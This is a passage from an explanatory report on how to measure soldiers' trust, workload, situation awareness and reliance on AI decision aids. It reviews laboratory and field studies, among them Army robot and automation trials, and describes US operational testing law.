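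If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the original operator's cutoff is almost ideal for a d′ of 1.39, even though it lets through 60% of the errors. Warning the operator to be more suspicious would reduce accuracy. A clearer display or better training might raise sensitivity, which d′ measures. At a d′ of 2.5, the best cutoff would give about 92% accuracy and let through about 10 errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates losses caused by following advice too often or too rarely from losses caused by failing to tell good advice from bad.

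The ideal cutoff also depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes overreliance as a cutoff that is too lenient for the stakes. If accepting a wrong recommendation were ten times as harmful as overriding a right one, the best cutoff for an operator with a d′ of 1.39 would accept only about half of the right recommendations and fewer than one in ten of the wrong ones. The aid may not be worth having if operators have to be this suspicious of it.

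In air defense, the consequences also differ between errors. An operator who accepts the label "hostile" for a friendly helicopter could kill its crew, while one who accepts "friendly" for an attack drone could lose the bridge. Testers should therefore divide the 40 errors by type and report how many of each the operator accepted.

Estimates of sensitivity (d′) are unreliable when the system makes few errors during a test. If an operator accepts none of five wrong recommendations, the false-alarm rate is zero and d′ is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of wrong recommendations accepted and 1 to the total number of wrong recommendations, which makes the rate 0.5/6, or about 8%. For an operator who follows 95% of the correct recommendations, d′ is then about 3.0. If the same operator had accepted one of the five wrong recommendations, d′ would be about 2.3 with the same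 correction.

Testers can't tell from these figures whether the advice changed the operator's mind. The operator might have labeled most of the 152 aircraft correctly without help, and if operators working alone reach 88%, the aid is making them worse. Testers need some trials without the aid to find this out. Researchers can also ask for an answer, show the advice and then ask again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and 20 used a multi-step procedure of this kind. Twenty of the 22 also used novices. The gunner does not have time to answer twice, and people who have already answered may be less willing to change their answer. Berger and colleagues found that people adopted advice that contradicted their own judgment only 34% of the time when the advice was right and 20% when it was wrong.

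### Why a high trust score is not a passing grade

Suppose a program requires an average trust score of 5.5 out of 7, and the soldiers average 6. That is a good result if the software is right 99% of the time, but a bad one if it is right 60% of the time. Trust scores also cannot be converted directly into accuracy rates, because a 6 does not mean that a soldier expects the software to be right six times out of seven.

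A better test is whether trust changes when performance does. Suppose the software is 95% accurate in open country and 60% accurate in a cluttered valley. One gunner rates their trust in it at 6 in both places, and another rates it at 6 in open country and 3 in the valley. The first gunner's average is higher, but the second has noticed the drop in accuracy, which could save a helicopter. Testers should then check whether the second gunner also accepts fewer wrong labels in the valley, since an overloaded gunner may follow the software even without trusting it.

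Razin, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Alexander, of the Pentagon's operational test office, warn that maximizing trust leads to overtrust and that vendors generally have an interest in maximizing it. A pass mark for trust would give them more reason to do so. A contractor could raise scores by demonstrating the software only on easy targets or hiding its uncertainty, and either would make soldiers' trust less accurate.

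Low trust scores still deserve attention, because soldiers who distrust good software may switch it off. Their written comments may explain the distrust. Trust scores are useful for finding problems, but a requirement should set limits on how often crews accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice under stated conditions.

### Workload

The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how badly they think they performed. In the original method, they also compare the six in pairs and choose which of each pair contributed more to their workload. Each of the 15 choices adds one to the chosen item's weight. Many researchers skip this step and use a simple average of the six ratings, known as the raw TLX.

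The two methods can give quite different answers:

| | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance (100 = failure) | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| **Score** | **50** (raw) | | **70** (weighted) |

A score of 50 or 70 doesn't show whether the gunner was overloaded, because the index has no general threshold for overload. It works better for comparing designs with the same crews. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) describes an Army Armaments Center study that used the index alongside crew performance to compare three crew layouts. Even then, testers should look at the six ratings separately, since a raw score of 50 could also come from a gunner who marked 50 for everything and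 never felt rushed.

People also have to rate the whole task from memory, so a rating for a two-hour watch may hardly reflect the eight seconds in which the gunner could not keep up. Testers can ask for ratings sooner or add a small second task, such as acknowledging a radio call. If the gunner takes much longer to answer the radio whenever a track appears, he or she probably has little spare capacity left.

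A low workload score can be a warning that the operator has stopped doing part of the job. A gunner who checks one label in five has less to do than one who checks them all, and will probably report less effort and time pressure. A designer who saw only the workload score might conclude that the software had helped. The designer would also need the log of accepted errors to see that the gunner had stopped checking most of the labels.

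Test pilots often use the Bedford scale instead, which rates workload from 1 to 10 according to how much spare capacity the pilot had. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) notes that such scales are based on the assumption that a human pilot's skill, alertness and judgment shape the result, and that nobody has yet developed one for testing aircraft with AI.

### Situation awareness

The best-known test of situation awareness is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Testers freeze a simulation at an unexpected moment, blank the screens and ask the operator what was happening. For example, a gunner might have to mark each aircraft on a map, say which one is following a helicopter's route, and predict which will reach a bridge first. These questions cover perception, understanding and anticipation. Testers score the answers against the simulator's record, then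 resume the scenario.

Asking soldiers factual questions about the situation is a much stronger test of awareness than asking how aware they felt, because they can't report what they failed to notice. But an average score can still hide the error that matters most. A gunner who answers nine of ten questions correctly scores 90%, even if the one they missed was about a friendly helicopter. Guessing also inflates the score, since a gunner who knows nothing will get about half of the yes-or-no questions right.

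Blanking the screens makes SAGAT partly a memory test. A gunner who can't remember an aircraft's altitude may still know where to find it on the screen in half a second, which could be a sensible way to work. The questions can also change what people do. A gunner who is asked about altitude in the first freeze may start memorizing altitudes. Varying the questions and the timing of the freezes reduces this problem.

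Questions about the outside world may also miss what the operator knows about the software. A gunner can know where every aircraft is without knowing that one of the labels is a guess. Testers should therefore also ask, for example, which labels depend on a missing IFF reply, or whether the radar has lost a track and picked it up again.

Testers can't freeze real aircraft or a company of soldiers in the middle of an assault. In live exercises, they can instead leave the displays on, ask short questions over the radio, and record each answer and how long it took. A gunner can look things up, as in real work, but the question adds to the workload and may draw attention to a track that the testers hoped the gunner would notice unaided.

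### Physiological measures

Sensors can continuously record heart rate, breathing, sweating, pupil size, brain activity and gaze direction without interrupting the task. They may also pick up reactions that operators are unaware of. Razin and Alexander note that surveys capture only what people consciously know, and recommend combining them with behavioral and physiological measures. However, they describe measuring trust from physiology as still a subject of research.

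Physiological signals are hard to interpret mainly because each has many possible causes. If the gunner's heart speeds up by 20 beats a minute when a label appears, the gunner may doubt the label, or believe it and be frightened of the drone. Climbing into the vehicle would have a similar effect. Pupils widen with mental effort but also in dim light. Researchers have to compare each person's readings with their own resting values and record heat, light and movement, which is much easier in a laboratory than in an armored vehicle.

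Eye tracking is probably the most useful of these for studying reliance, because it can show whether the gunner looked at the radar picture before accepting a label. If testers plant errors in the labels, it can also distinguish a gunner who never looks from one who looks and still accepts the wrong label.

### The armaments study with 114 soldiers

In 2023 the Department of Defense set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation to develop ways of checking whether AI systems deserve trust and whether users trust them appropriately. An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey took on AI-enabled weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, report that it collected data from 114 soldiers, mainly infantry, at six kinds of event:

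| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Worked through two attacks without robots, then with those expected by 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched four drone capabilities, handled equipment and heard about failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Fought mock battles over three weeks; 11 trained with and used an armed drone |
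| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | 18 used drones to drop training rounds; 6 trained with an armed four-legged robot |

The researchers thought existing trust scales were too general for weapons and based mostly on data from civilians or inexperienced military personnel. They wrote a new questionnaire with help from people at West Point, including a major and a sergeant first class with wide experience of military schools. It asked soldiers to compare AI with a "battle buddy" at jobs such as staying concealed, providing covering fire and avoiding fire on friendly troops. Soldiers answered with ratings from 1 to 5, true-or-false choices and short written comments.

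The team then ran a factor analysis on responses from the virtual, force-on-force and integration events to find groups of questions that people tended to answer in similar ways. Of the four groups it produced, the first concerned following the mission plan and working properly, the second negligence or danger, and the third how the device compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because questions that expressed trust counted negatively. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust," partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

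This result was useful because the Army learned that the questionnaire needed work before anyone used its scores to judge a weapon. The three events involved only 67 soldiers and different machines, including drones, walking robots and planning software. Some of the odd factors could reflect differences between the machines instead of different kinds of trust.

The live-fire event could have tested more directly whether trust followed performance, because the researchers assigned soldiers to three groups whose drones performed with different levels of success. But the exercise ended when all three drones were broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers zeroed its weapon and completed a practice round.

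The team also attached audio recorders and body cameras to soldiers and followed them for a month, from before their training until after the mock battles. These recordings may be more informative than the questionnaire because they show what soldiers did when a device failed. The team was still analyzing the recordings when it published, and has not reported how often soldiers trusted a device too much or too little.

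The laboratory's other surveys produced clearer advice for designers. In one, 88 soldiers most often asked for weapons that were simple and reliable and would not slow the unit down. Soldiers also wanted kill switches and a display of the system's status. One wrote, "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me." Another survey asked 22 soldiers how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its report. Their answers could help set thresholds for a display, but they describe only what soldiers expect to do. A test would still need to record what soldiers do when the display shows, for example, 80% confidence.

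### Planting realistic errors

Testers can measure how often soldiers accept wrong advice only if the aid sometimes gives it. An aid that is normally wrong 2% of the time would have to make about 2,000 recommendations to produce 40 errors. Raising the error rate to 20% produces 40 errors in 200 recommendations, but it also gives soldiers good reason to be more careful than they would be in service.

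Soldiers may notice frequent errors quickly. In Porter and Fealing's experiment, people's use of the helper settled into a steady pattern after about 15 trials on average. At a 20% error rate, the first 15 recommendations have a 96% chance of including at least one error. At a 2% rate, the chance is only 26%, so most soldiers would form their habits before seeing the software fail. A test with frequent errors could therefore seriously underestimate how many errors soldiers would accept in the field.

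Testers can give each soldier a long run at the normal error rate and plant a single important mistake near the end. They count only the response to that mistake, since the soldier may be more careful afterward. This is realistic, but 40 observations require 40 soldiers. A compromise is to test one group this way and another with frequent errors. If the first group accepts 70% of wrong labels and the second accepts 40%, the 30-point difference is an estimate of how much the artificially high error rate changes behavior.

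The mistakes also need to be believable. If testers reverse labels at random, some of the errors will be absurd, such as a slow helicopter labeled as a missile, and soldiers will catch them easily. Real software is more likely to fail on clutter, partly hidden objects and unusual angles, where soldiers also struggle. Recording real failures and replaying them with the original sensor data is better. Mezzacappa's team did something similar, and its virtual environment included errors that people and machines had made in the tabletop and live exercises.

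If one crew also tells the next that the software labeled a friendly helicopter hostile in the third scenario, the next crew will expect the error. Testers can change the order and location of the errors between crews and ask everyone afterward what they had heard or suspected. They can also compare how often soldiers check labels during the test and during ordinary training. If soldiers check 90% of labels in the test and 40% in training, the test has probably changed the behavior it was supposed to measure.

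Testers should tell soldiers that the software makes mistakes. They can give soldiers the same information about its limits that a unit would receive with the real system, without revealing when an error will come. They should plant false labels only when weapons are simulated or disabled, and explain the planted errors afterward. Without that explanation, soldiers might return to their units believing that software with a 2% error rate is wrong 20% of the time.

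## What user studies have found in the laboratory and in the field

Much of the evidence about soldiers and AI comes from laboratory studies of people who are not soldiers, typically university students who spend an hour or two with a simulated robot. Researchers control what the robot does and what the students see. Studies with real crews are rarer and usually take place at Army exercises, where researchers have far less control. Laboratory studies have found that explaining a machine's reasoning helps less reliably than theory predicted, and that requiring human consent can make decisions worse. Field studies have found that crews sometimes put the automation aside and do the job by hand.

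### Explaining the machine's reasoning

The SAT model predicts that each added level of information on a robot's display will improve the operator's awareness. That prediction failed in a simulation run by Boyce and colleagues, who divided 45 students equally among three displays. The students watched an icon of a small robotic vehicle travel with a squad through six scenarios.

The basic display had four colored icons for the state of the vehicle's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications. The reasoning display added map zones showing where shelling, terrain or radio conditions would help or hinder the vehicle. The full display also showed how certain the zones were and the vehicle's predicted state at the end of the route. During each scenario, the students answered questions about what was happening.

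| Average result | Basic display | Reasoning display | Full display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on four questions that every display could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Score on why the vehicle's condition had worsened | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Trust before and after (scale of 11 to 77) | 54.6, then 52.7 | 57.2, then 60.7 | 61.5, then 60.1 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 38 | 37 | 41 |

The full display had the lowest average on the four shared questions, although it should have produced the best awareness. The differences were small, and follow-up comparisons on the individual questions showed no significant differences. The large gap on the "why" question is weak support for the theory because the basic display did not contain the answer. The researchers left that question out when they compared all three groups. They also found no significant difference between the reasoning and full displays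 on a wider set of questions.

The workload prediction also failed, since the small rise with the full display was not significant. The trust prediction had mixed results. On one questionnaire, trust rose only with the reasoning display, and the pattern of change differed between groups (p = 0.045), but another questionnaire showed no such difference. With 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects, and Boyce and colleagues suggest treating it as a pilot study.

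Its most useful result came from asking students which parts of the display had helped them. Eleven of the 15 with the reasoning display named the map zones. Among those with the full display, only three named the zones, 12 named the basic status icons, and nobody named the forecasts or the uncertainty markings. The students with the most information seem to have relied on the simplest part of it.

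These students only watched, so the experiment could not show whether explanations help people reject bad advice. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments that tested this. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, a drone and a ground robot while watching camera feeds for threats and answering messages. When a possible hazard appeared ahead, the software agent RoboLeader proposed a detour, which the participant had to accept or reject. The proposals were right 66% of the time. Some participants saw only the proposal, others also saw the reason for it, and a third group saw the proposal, the reason and when RoboLeader had received its information.

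Sixty people, with an average age of 21, completed the first experiment, in which the map showed hazards on the current route but not on the detour. When the agent gave a reason for its proposals, people accepted fewer wrong ones. When it also gave the time of the report behind the reason, performance got worse again, and people's trust matched the agent's abilities less well. The researchers had predicted both effects. One likely cause of the second is that an old report can still be true, so the time gave people something else to judge without helping them judge it.

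In the second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the detour, so participants could already see much of what the explanation would have told them. Giving the reason made little difference. Adding the time still seemed to do harm, since people performed worse and decided faster. Individual differences, such as spatial ability, appeared to matter more than access to the agent's reasoning.

The convoy results fit the prediction that an explanation helps when it gives operators information they need and can't already see, and they count against the broader idea that more transparency is always better. For example, "A friendly helicopter used this route an hour ago" might help the gunner at the bridge, while "track data 40 seconds old" might only add doubt.

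### Why the evidence on transparency is mixed

Explanations have done better in experiments where operators of several vehicles choose between plans. In the task used in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), an agent proposes ways to defend a base with air, ground and sea vehicles. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 transparency experiments. It reports that in one task like Mercado's, people accepted more of the right plans and rejected more of the wrong ones as the display revealed more, and that a similar experiment found the same. This is good evidence because it measures responses to right and wrong advice separately.

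More transparent automation probably improves people's use of it only modestly. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* describes an Australian experiment in which 73 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions. The researchers based the sample size on their own earlier experiments, where more transparent displays had improved people's use of automation by 0.43 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. Transparency may also slow people down. In van de Merwe and colleagues' review, one experiment with several vehicles found slower responses to more transparent proposals, and another found no clear difference. A base commander can perhaps spare a few extra seconds, but they would take up much of the eight seconds the gunner has.

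A user survey could misrepresent the effects of showing uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that people seemed to find an interface less usable when it showed uncertainty, but performed better with it. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that adding uncertainty did not raise trust any further, which is a failure only if the goal is to raise trust. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, a study of brain signals during teamwork, cites an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated drone swarm. Trust based on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust based on transparency made them better at rejecting its mistakes.

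Across 17 experiments, van de Merwe and colleagues found a trend in favor of transparency, but the results for situation awareness were split between improvement and no effect. Workload increased in only two experiments. Part of the disagreement about awareness comes from how it was measured. In one experiment, transparency improved participants' awareness as measured by SAGAT's factual questions but made no difference to how they rated their own awareness.

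Another problem is that 12 of the 17 studies used participants who were not experts in the task. An exception is a set of three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, whose work with nuclear operators also started the dispute over the lumberjack effect. Licensed operators responded faster and reported less workload when the control room showed what the automation was doing to individual components. But separate screens describing the work of a plant-wide agent brought no clear benefit when something went wrong, and even these experts noticed fewer deviations in the plant. This is a reason to test where the gunner sees an explanation as well as what it contains, because a second screen could draw attention away from the radar picture.

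### Requiring consent or allowing an override

Army-funded researchers at the University of Central Florida studied how to divide work between people and robots, using a 1/35-scale model of an Iraqi city and robotic vehicles at the same scale. On each mission, a person or a machine had to spot a significant object and stop the robot, identify the object, and choose a response under rules of engagement written by the researchers. Barnes, Chen and colleagues (2013) summarize the results in *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments*.

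In the manual condition, a person spotted objects, identified them and chose responses. In the autonomous condition, software did all three, although the operator could override its identification and response. In the shared condition, software spotted objects and chose responses while the person identified the objects. The manual operators spotted 37% of the objects, compared with 67% in the autonomous condition and 58% in the shared one.

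The nine-point gap between the two automated conditions may be chance. It can't come from who did the spotting, because software did it in both. The much larger gap between manual control and either automated condition supports the prediction that people busy driving a robot will miss unexpected objects.

The shared arrangement gave the best results for identifying objects and responding to them, except when the operator's workload was high. This supports Parasuraman and colleagues' advice to choose a level of automation for each stage of a task. It also complicates the advice to leave the choice of action to a person, since software was better at choosing the response. But these responses came from written rules, which software can apply easily once someone has identified the object. Deciding whether an unfamiliar aircraft is hostile depends less on such rules.

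A second experiment used a computer simulation in which pedestrians crossed a robot's path. Under "management by consent," the robot stopped and proposed a response, and the operator had to approve or change it. Under "management by exception," the robot went ahead with its own choice unless the operator overrode it. In a third version, the robot acted alone. The software chose the right response either 60% or 90% of the time.

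Management by exception, in which operators could only override the software's decisions, gave the best results overall. When the software was 90% reliable, these operators were almost as accurate as the robot acting alone, while operators whose consent was required changed too many correct decisions. When it was 60% reliable, the operators with an override corrected many of its bad decisions. People trusted the consent arrangement more than full autonomy but performed worse with it, so a designer who chose between the two by trust score would have picked the less accurate one.

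These arrangements resemble the gunner's two possible weapons, one semi-autonomous and the other supervised autonomous. The experiment undermines the assumption that a consent button always improves decisions, but it doesn't show that the supervised weapon is safer. The simulated operators had a robot and some pedestrians to watch, whereas a distracted Patriot crew could miss the moment to intervene. Average accuracy also counts all mistakes as equally serious.

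Other experiments in the 2013 review suggest that the effort of checking matters as much as the number of errors. In one, people supervised several robots with the help of RoboLeader, which was prone either to false alarms or to missing problems. Earlier research had found false alarms more damaging, because people start to ignore a system that raises too many. In this experiment, however, people scanned for targets better with the version prone to false alarms. They could dismiss a false alarm with a glance at the map, but with the version that missed problems they had to keep checking the map. A warning system that errs toward false alarms might therefore suit the gunner if the radar picture is always in view, but not if checking it means opening another screen.

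In a later experiment, RoboLeader directed four robots to trap a moving vehicle. It succeeded 86% of the time alone and 96% when a person chose the robots' end points, but the difference was not statistically significant. A visual aid that showed how far the robots had strayed from the best solution had little effect, probably because the map already gave people enough information. In the second convoy experiment, explanations also added little to a good map.

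### Advice about aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a task closer to the gunner's. Their sample was far larger, but participants did not need military experience. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia, decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly or fully obscured aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.

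In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion and the person could switch answers. The instructions described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained.

Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who know a little would rely on it too much, and people who know a lot would fall in between. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index of AI background. In their statistical model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. This supports the predicted rise and fall, although the estimates for people with the most background are less certain because there were few of them. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions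 about AI correctly.

The switching rate does not show who relied on AI too much, because about half the advice was wrong by design and the main analysis counted switches to right and wrong answers the same. When an adviser is no better than a coin toss, neither 25% nor 16% is the correct amount of reliance. The adviser would have agreed with people's first answers about half the time. If nobody switched in those cases, the overall rate of 23% means that people switched in about 46% of disagreements.

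A supplementary analysis is more informative because it measured how often people's switches were in the right direction. Among those who had done poorly during practice, the share of good switches rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This supports the idea that experience helps people judge advice, at least when they are bad at the task.

Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only about 2 percentage points. The description had a substantial effect on people who already trusted AI more than average and a smaller effect on the rest. If soldiers respond the same way, telling a skeptical crew that the software has passed its tests will do little to change how they use it.

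People's own ability made a larger difference. Those who identified every practice aircraft correctly switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who identified none correctly. This weakens the case for using the public to predict soldiers' behavior, which Horowitz and Kahn defend by arguing that there is no reason to expect the two groups to differ on this task. Their participants averaged only 2.65 out of 5 in practice, barely better than guessing. A gunner trained to recognize aircraft should do much better, and would probably switch less often as a result.

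### Weaponized robots in live gunnery

At Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, crews in manned vehicles worked with unmanned, armed vehicles during live-fire gunnery and other training exercises. Brewer, Baker and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* that the crews often reached qualifying scores. But the soldiers expressed low to moderate trust, did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the technology, even after substantial training.

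A qualifying gunnery score shows that the crew hit enough targets under the rules, not that the automation helped. If a crew does most of the work by hand, its score mainly reflects skills the soldiers already had, so an official who saw only the scores might overestimate how well the soldiers and automation had worked together. These crews might have scored even higher with no automation to manage, or much higher if they had used it fully.

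Brewer and colleagues suggest that soldiers may have responded this way because the technology was at an early stage and completely new to them. These two explanations call for different remedies. If the automation often failed, the soldiers' low trust was justified and engineers should fix it. If it worked but felt unfamiliar, the crews needed more practice.

Other causes could produce the same behavior. The automation may have taken longer to set up than doing the job by hand. Crews who wanted to pass may have stuck with methods they knew. Working by hand may also have kept trust low, as Lee and See's loop predicts. A follow-up study could separate these explanations by looking for different patterns in the vehicle logs:

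| Explanation | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| The automation was unreliable | Crews avoid the functions that fail often but use the ones that work |
| It was unfamiliar | Manual control declines over several days, with no change to the software |
| It took too long to use | Crews use it when they have time and drop it in fast engagements |
| Crews were protecting their scores | Crews use it more in unscored practice than in scored runs |
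| Crews never saw it succeed | Use rises after a few runs in which crews have to let it work |

The right fix before fielding depends on why soldiers don't rely on a function. Retraining them to use one that fails one time in five would make the crew less safe, because they would rely on it more. Redesigning a reliable function would waste money if soldiers avoid it simply because they have had only a week with it.

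Brewer and colleagues also analyzed what crew members said. The better-performing crews spoke more formally and used more words about perception, such as seeing and hearing. This gives some support to Huang and colleagues' proposal to measure how well a crew is working from its radio traffic. It doesn't show that formal speech improves shooting, since well-drilled crews may be better at both.

### What soldiers have told weapon designers

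The Fort Carson crews reacted to existing equipment, but soldiers can also influence a weapon before a prototype exists. In *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) surveyed soldiers online and at Army exercises between December 2023 and September 2024. In one of the four surveys, soldiers asked for simple, reliable weapons with kill switches. The other three covered robots on the battlefield and how far soldiers would act on an AI's reports.

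Soldiers' views on lethal autonomous weapons ranged from never using them to letting AI identify, target and attack. They were generally more comfortable with AI for surveillance and for finding and identifying targets. They expected autonomous weapons to make units deadlier and reduce workload, but did not regard them as teammates. They also expected to have to stay near the weapons and watch them more closely. This conflicts with the expected drop in workload, since a soldier guarding a robot may have more to do than before. Designers should therefore measure the workload of supervising the weapon as well as the tasks it takes over.

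The answers about accuracy are harder to use. In written comments, soldiers asked for at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100% for friendly troops and civilians. But the 22 soldiers in the confidence survey required, on average, 70% to 80% confidence before acting on an AI's report. If the software's confidence figures were accurate, a report at 75% confidence would be wrong one time in four.

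The two answers may be compatible, because the confidence survey covered several steps from finding a target to attacking it, and a soldier might reasonably accept 70% confidence for pointing a camera but not for firing. Alternatively, soldiers may not have thought of a confidence figure as an error rate. In that case, a display that simply turned green at 75% could be dangerous. Another survey asked how these thresholds change under looser or tighter rules for opening fire, but it had only ten respondents.

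Soldiers also asked for records of past successes and failures on similar missions, and for the results of independent tests in difficult conditions. Commanders especially wanted to try the weapon themselves. These requests suggest that a manufacturer's demonstration would not satisfy them.

Mezzacappa and colleagues acknowledge that some of their survey questions were hard to read and that the surveys did not separate semi-autonomous from fully autonomous weapons clearly enough. They also acknowledge that many answers were speculation about systems the soldiers had never used. They want future surveys to question soldiers after they have used a specific weapon hands-on. Designers would still need to watch soldiers as well as ask them, because the Fort Carson crews show that a soldier may request a function and then do the job by hand.

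### The breaching trials at Fort Bragg

In August 2026, soldiers and companies spent 12 days at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, trying out robots for breaching, which means clearing a path through mines and obstacles under fire. *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* (Allums, 2026) is the Army's account of the event, Project Sandhills 2.0. ("Attritable" means cheap enough to lose.) Soldiers planned routes on a screen and sent self-driving pickup trucks to make the breach. Other equipment included small drones, software for finding mines, and a truck-mounted turret that shoots down drones once a person authorizes it to fire.

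The Army calls the Fort Bragg event a test, while Defense Daily's *Interview with Col. Burges and Col. Monaghan* calls it a demonstration. A demonstration shows that equipment can do something at least once, whereas in a test the organizers define failure beforehand, record every attempt and report the failures. Allums describes successful breaches and drones shot down within seconds, but gives no count of failed attempts, no comparison with soldiers breaching in the usual way and no measure of how operators behaved. On the public evidence, the event was a demonstration that also let soldiers comment on the designs.

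Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026) reports that a turret destroyed two targets as they flew overhead. Even if those were its only two attempts, two hits can't rule out a very poor weapon, because a turret that hits just 22% of its targets would have about a 5% chance of hitting both. The hits also provide no information about the person who authorized the shots.

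Testing how well the soldier who authorizes the turret's shots catches its mistakes would require some targets that it should not shoot. At Fort Bragg, friendly drones were launching from the other end of the same range. Testers could have flown some of them past the turret with its gun unloaded, had the software label a few as hostile, and counted how often soldiers approved the shot. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had authorized the missile launch, so requiring human authorization does not ensure that someone will catch the system's mistakes. Trials like these would measure how often soldiers do.

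A demonstration, like a soldier touchpoint, can still expose design problems early, and Oliverio (2026) writes in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* that feedback was one of the event's purposes. More formal evidence may come from later assessments. Defense Daily reported that the Army planned further assessments before a fall exercise at the National Training Center. Oliverio adds that a separate Army program chose four companies in July to build breaching prototypes, with an assessment due in early 2027.

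### What each setting can reveal

Soldiers often respond to a troublesome aid by not using it. Participants in the laboratory studies could not do this, so the studies could not have found what happened at Fort Carson. In the convoy experiments, participants could reject a proposal, but they could not switch RoboLeader off and plan routes in their own way. In the scale city, the researchers decided who worked by hand. This control let them attribute a change in performance to the display or the division of work.

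At Fort Carson, the crews had that freedom, but the researchers could not isolate the reason for their choices. Live-fire events are also expensive, and crews differ in skill and face different weather and equipment faults. A small difference between two groups of crews may therefore reflect who was in each group more than the effect of the automation.

Field experiments at Fort Benning show that researchers can combine realism with some experimental control. Army researchers worked with the infantry school to compare ways for soldiers on foot to operate robots. Barnes and colleagues report that soldiers chose menu items faster by voice, but that hand controls were better for continuous movements such as steering. A survey asking whether soldiers liked voice control would not have shown this difference.

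Another Fort Benning experiment gave soldiers a head-controlled camera and stereo vision, so that they felt present where the robot was. They preferred this to ordinary controls, although it did not significantly improve target detection, awareness or workload. The task was fairly easy. When the researchers made it harder and added directional sound, soldiers identified targets better, responded faster and reported less workload. Trials that are too easy can hide a design's benefits or its dangers.

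None of these settings includes real danger. The students in the robot-vehicle experiment earned $15 an hour and risked nothing, and gunnery targets do not return fire. Wartime cases such as the Patriot shootdowns involve danger, but they include no comparison group of crews who caught the same kind of error.

Researchers could still get stronger evidence from the next gunnery event. Each crew could complete half its runs with an automated function and half without it, in random order, so that researchers compare each crew with itself. Crews could ignore the function on the runs where they have it, and the vehicle would log when they did. Suppose 12 crews take part. If the function makes no difference, each crew is equally likely to score better with it or without it, and the chance that at least ten of the 12 score better with it is about 2%. A result like that would be good evidence that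 having the function helps, even from a small event, and researchers could check the logs to see whether those crews had used it.

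## What US rules ask to be shown about operators, and who checks

No rule requires the Army to compare crews working with and without an automated function. US rules and guidance on testing come from laws, Pentagon directives and manuals, and Pentagon guidebooks. Only Congress can change the laws. The directives and manuals bind Pentagon staff, but the Pentagon's leaders can revise them and sometimes waive them. The guidebooks are only advice.

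### What the law requires

Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code, the most expensive weapon programs can't go beyond low-rate production until they complete an operational test. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, must also report on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Section 139 defines an operational test as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of a weapon's use by "typical military users." A simulation alone does not count, and the contractor's engineers would not be typical users.

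The law requires a test and a report, but the weapon does not have to pass. The Secretary of Defense can order full production despite a highly critical report. According to a CNN story carried by KTVZ, the test office has no enforcement mechanism and can't shut a program down. Its influence depends on who reads its reports. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam and the Sergeant York air-defense gun failing tests, according to an August letter from Senator Warren's office (2026).

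These sections do not mention trust, workload or situation awareness. A program could meet them by having ordinary gunners shoot at drones and counting the hits, without recording how many wrong labels the gunners accepted.

### Directive 3000.09

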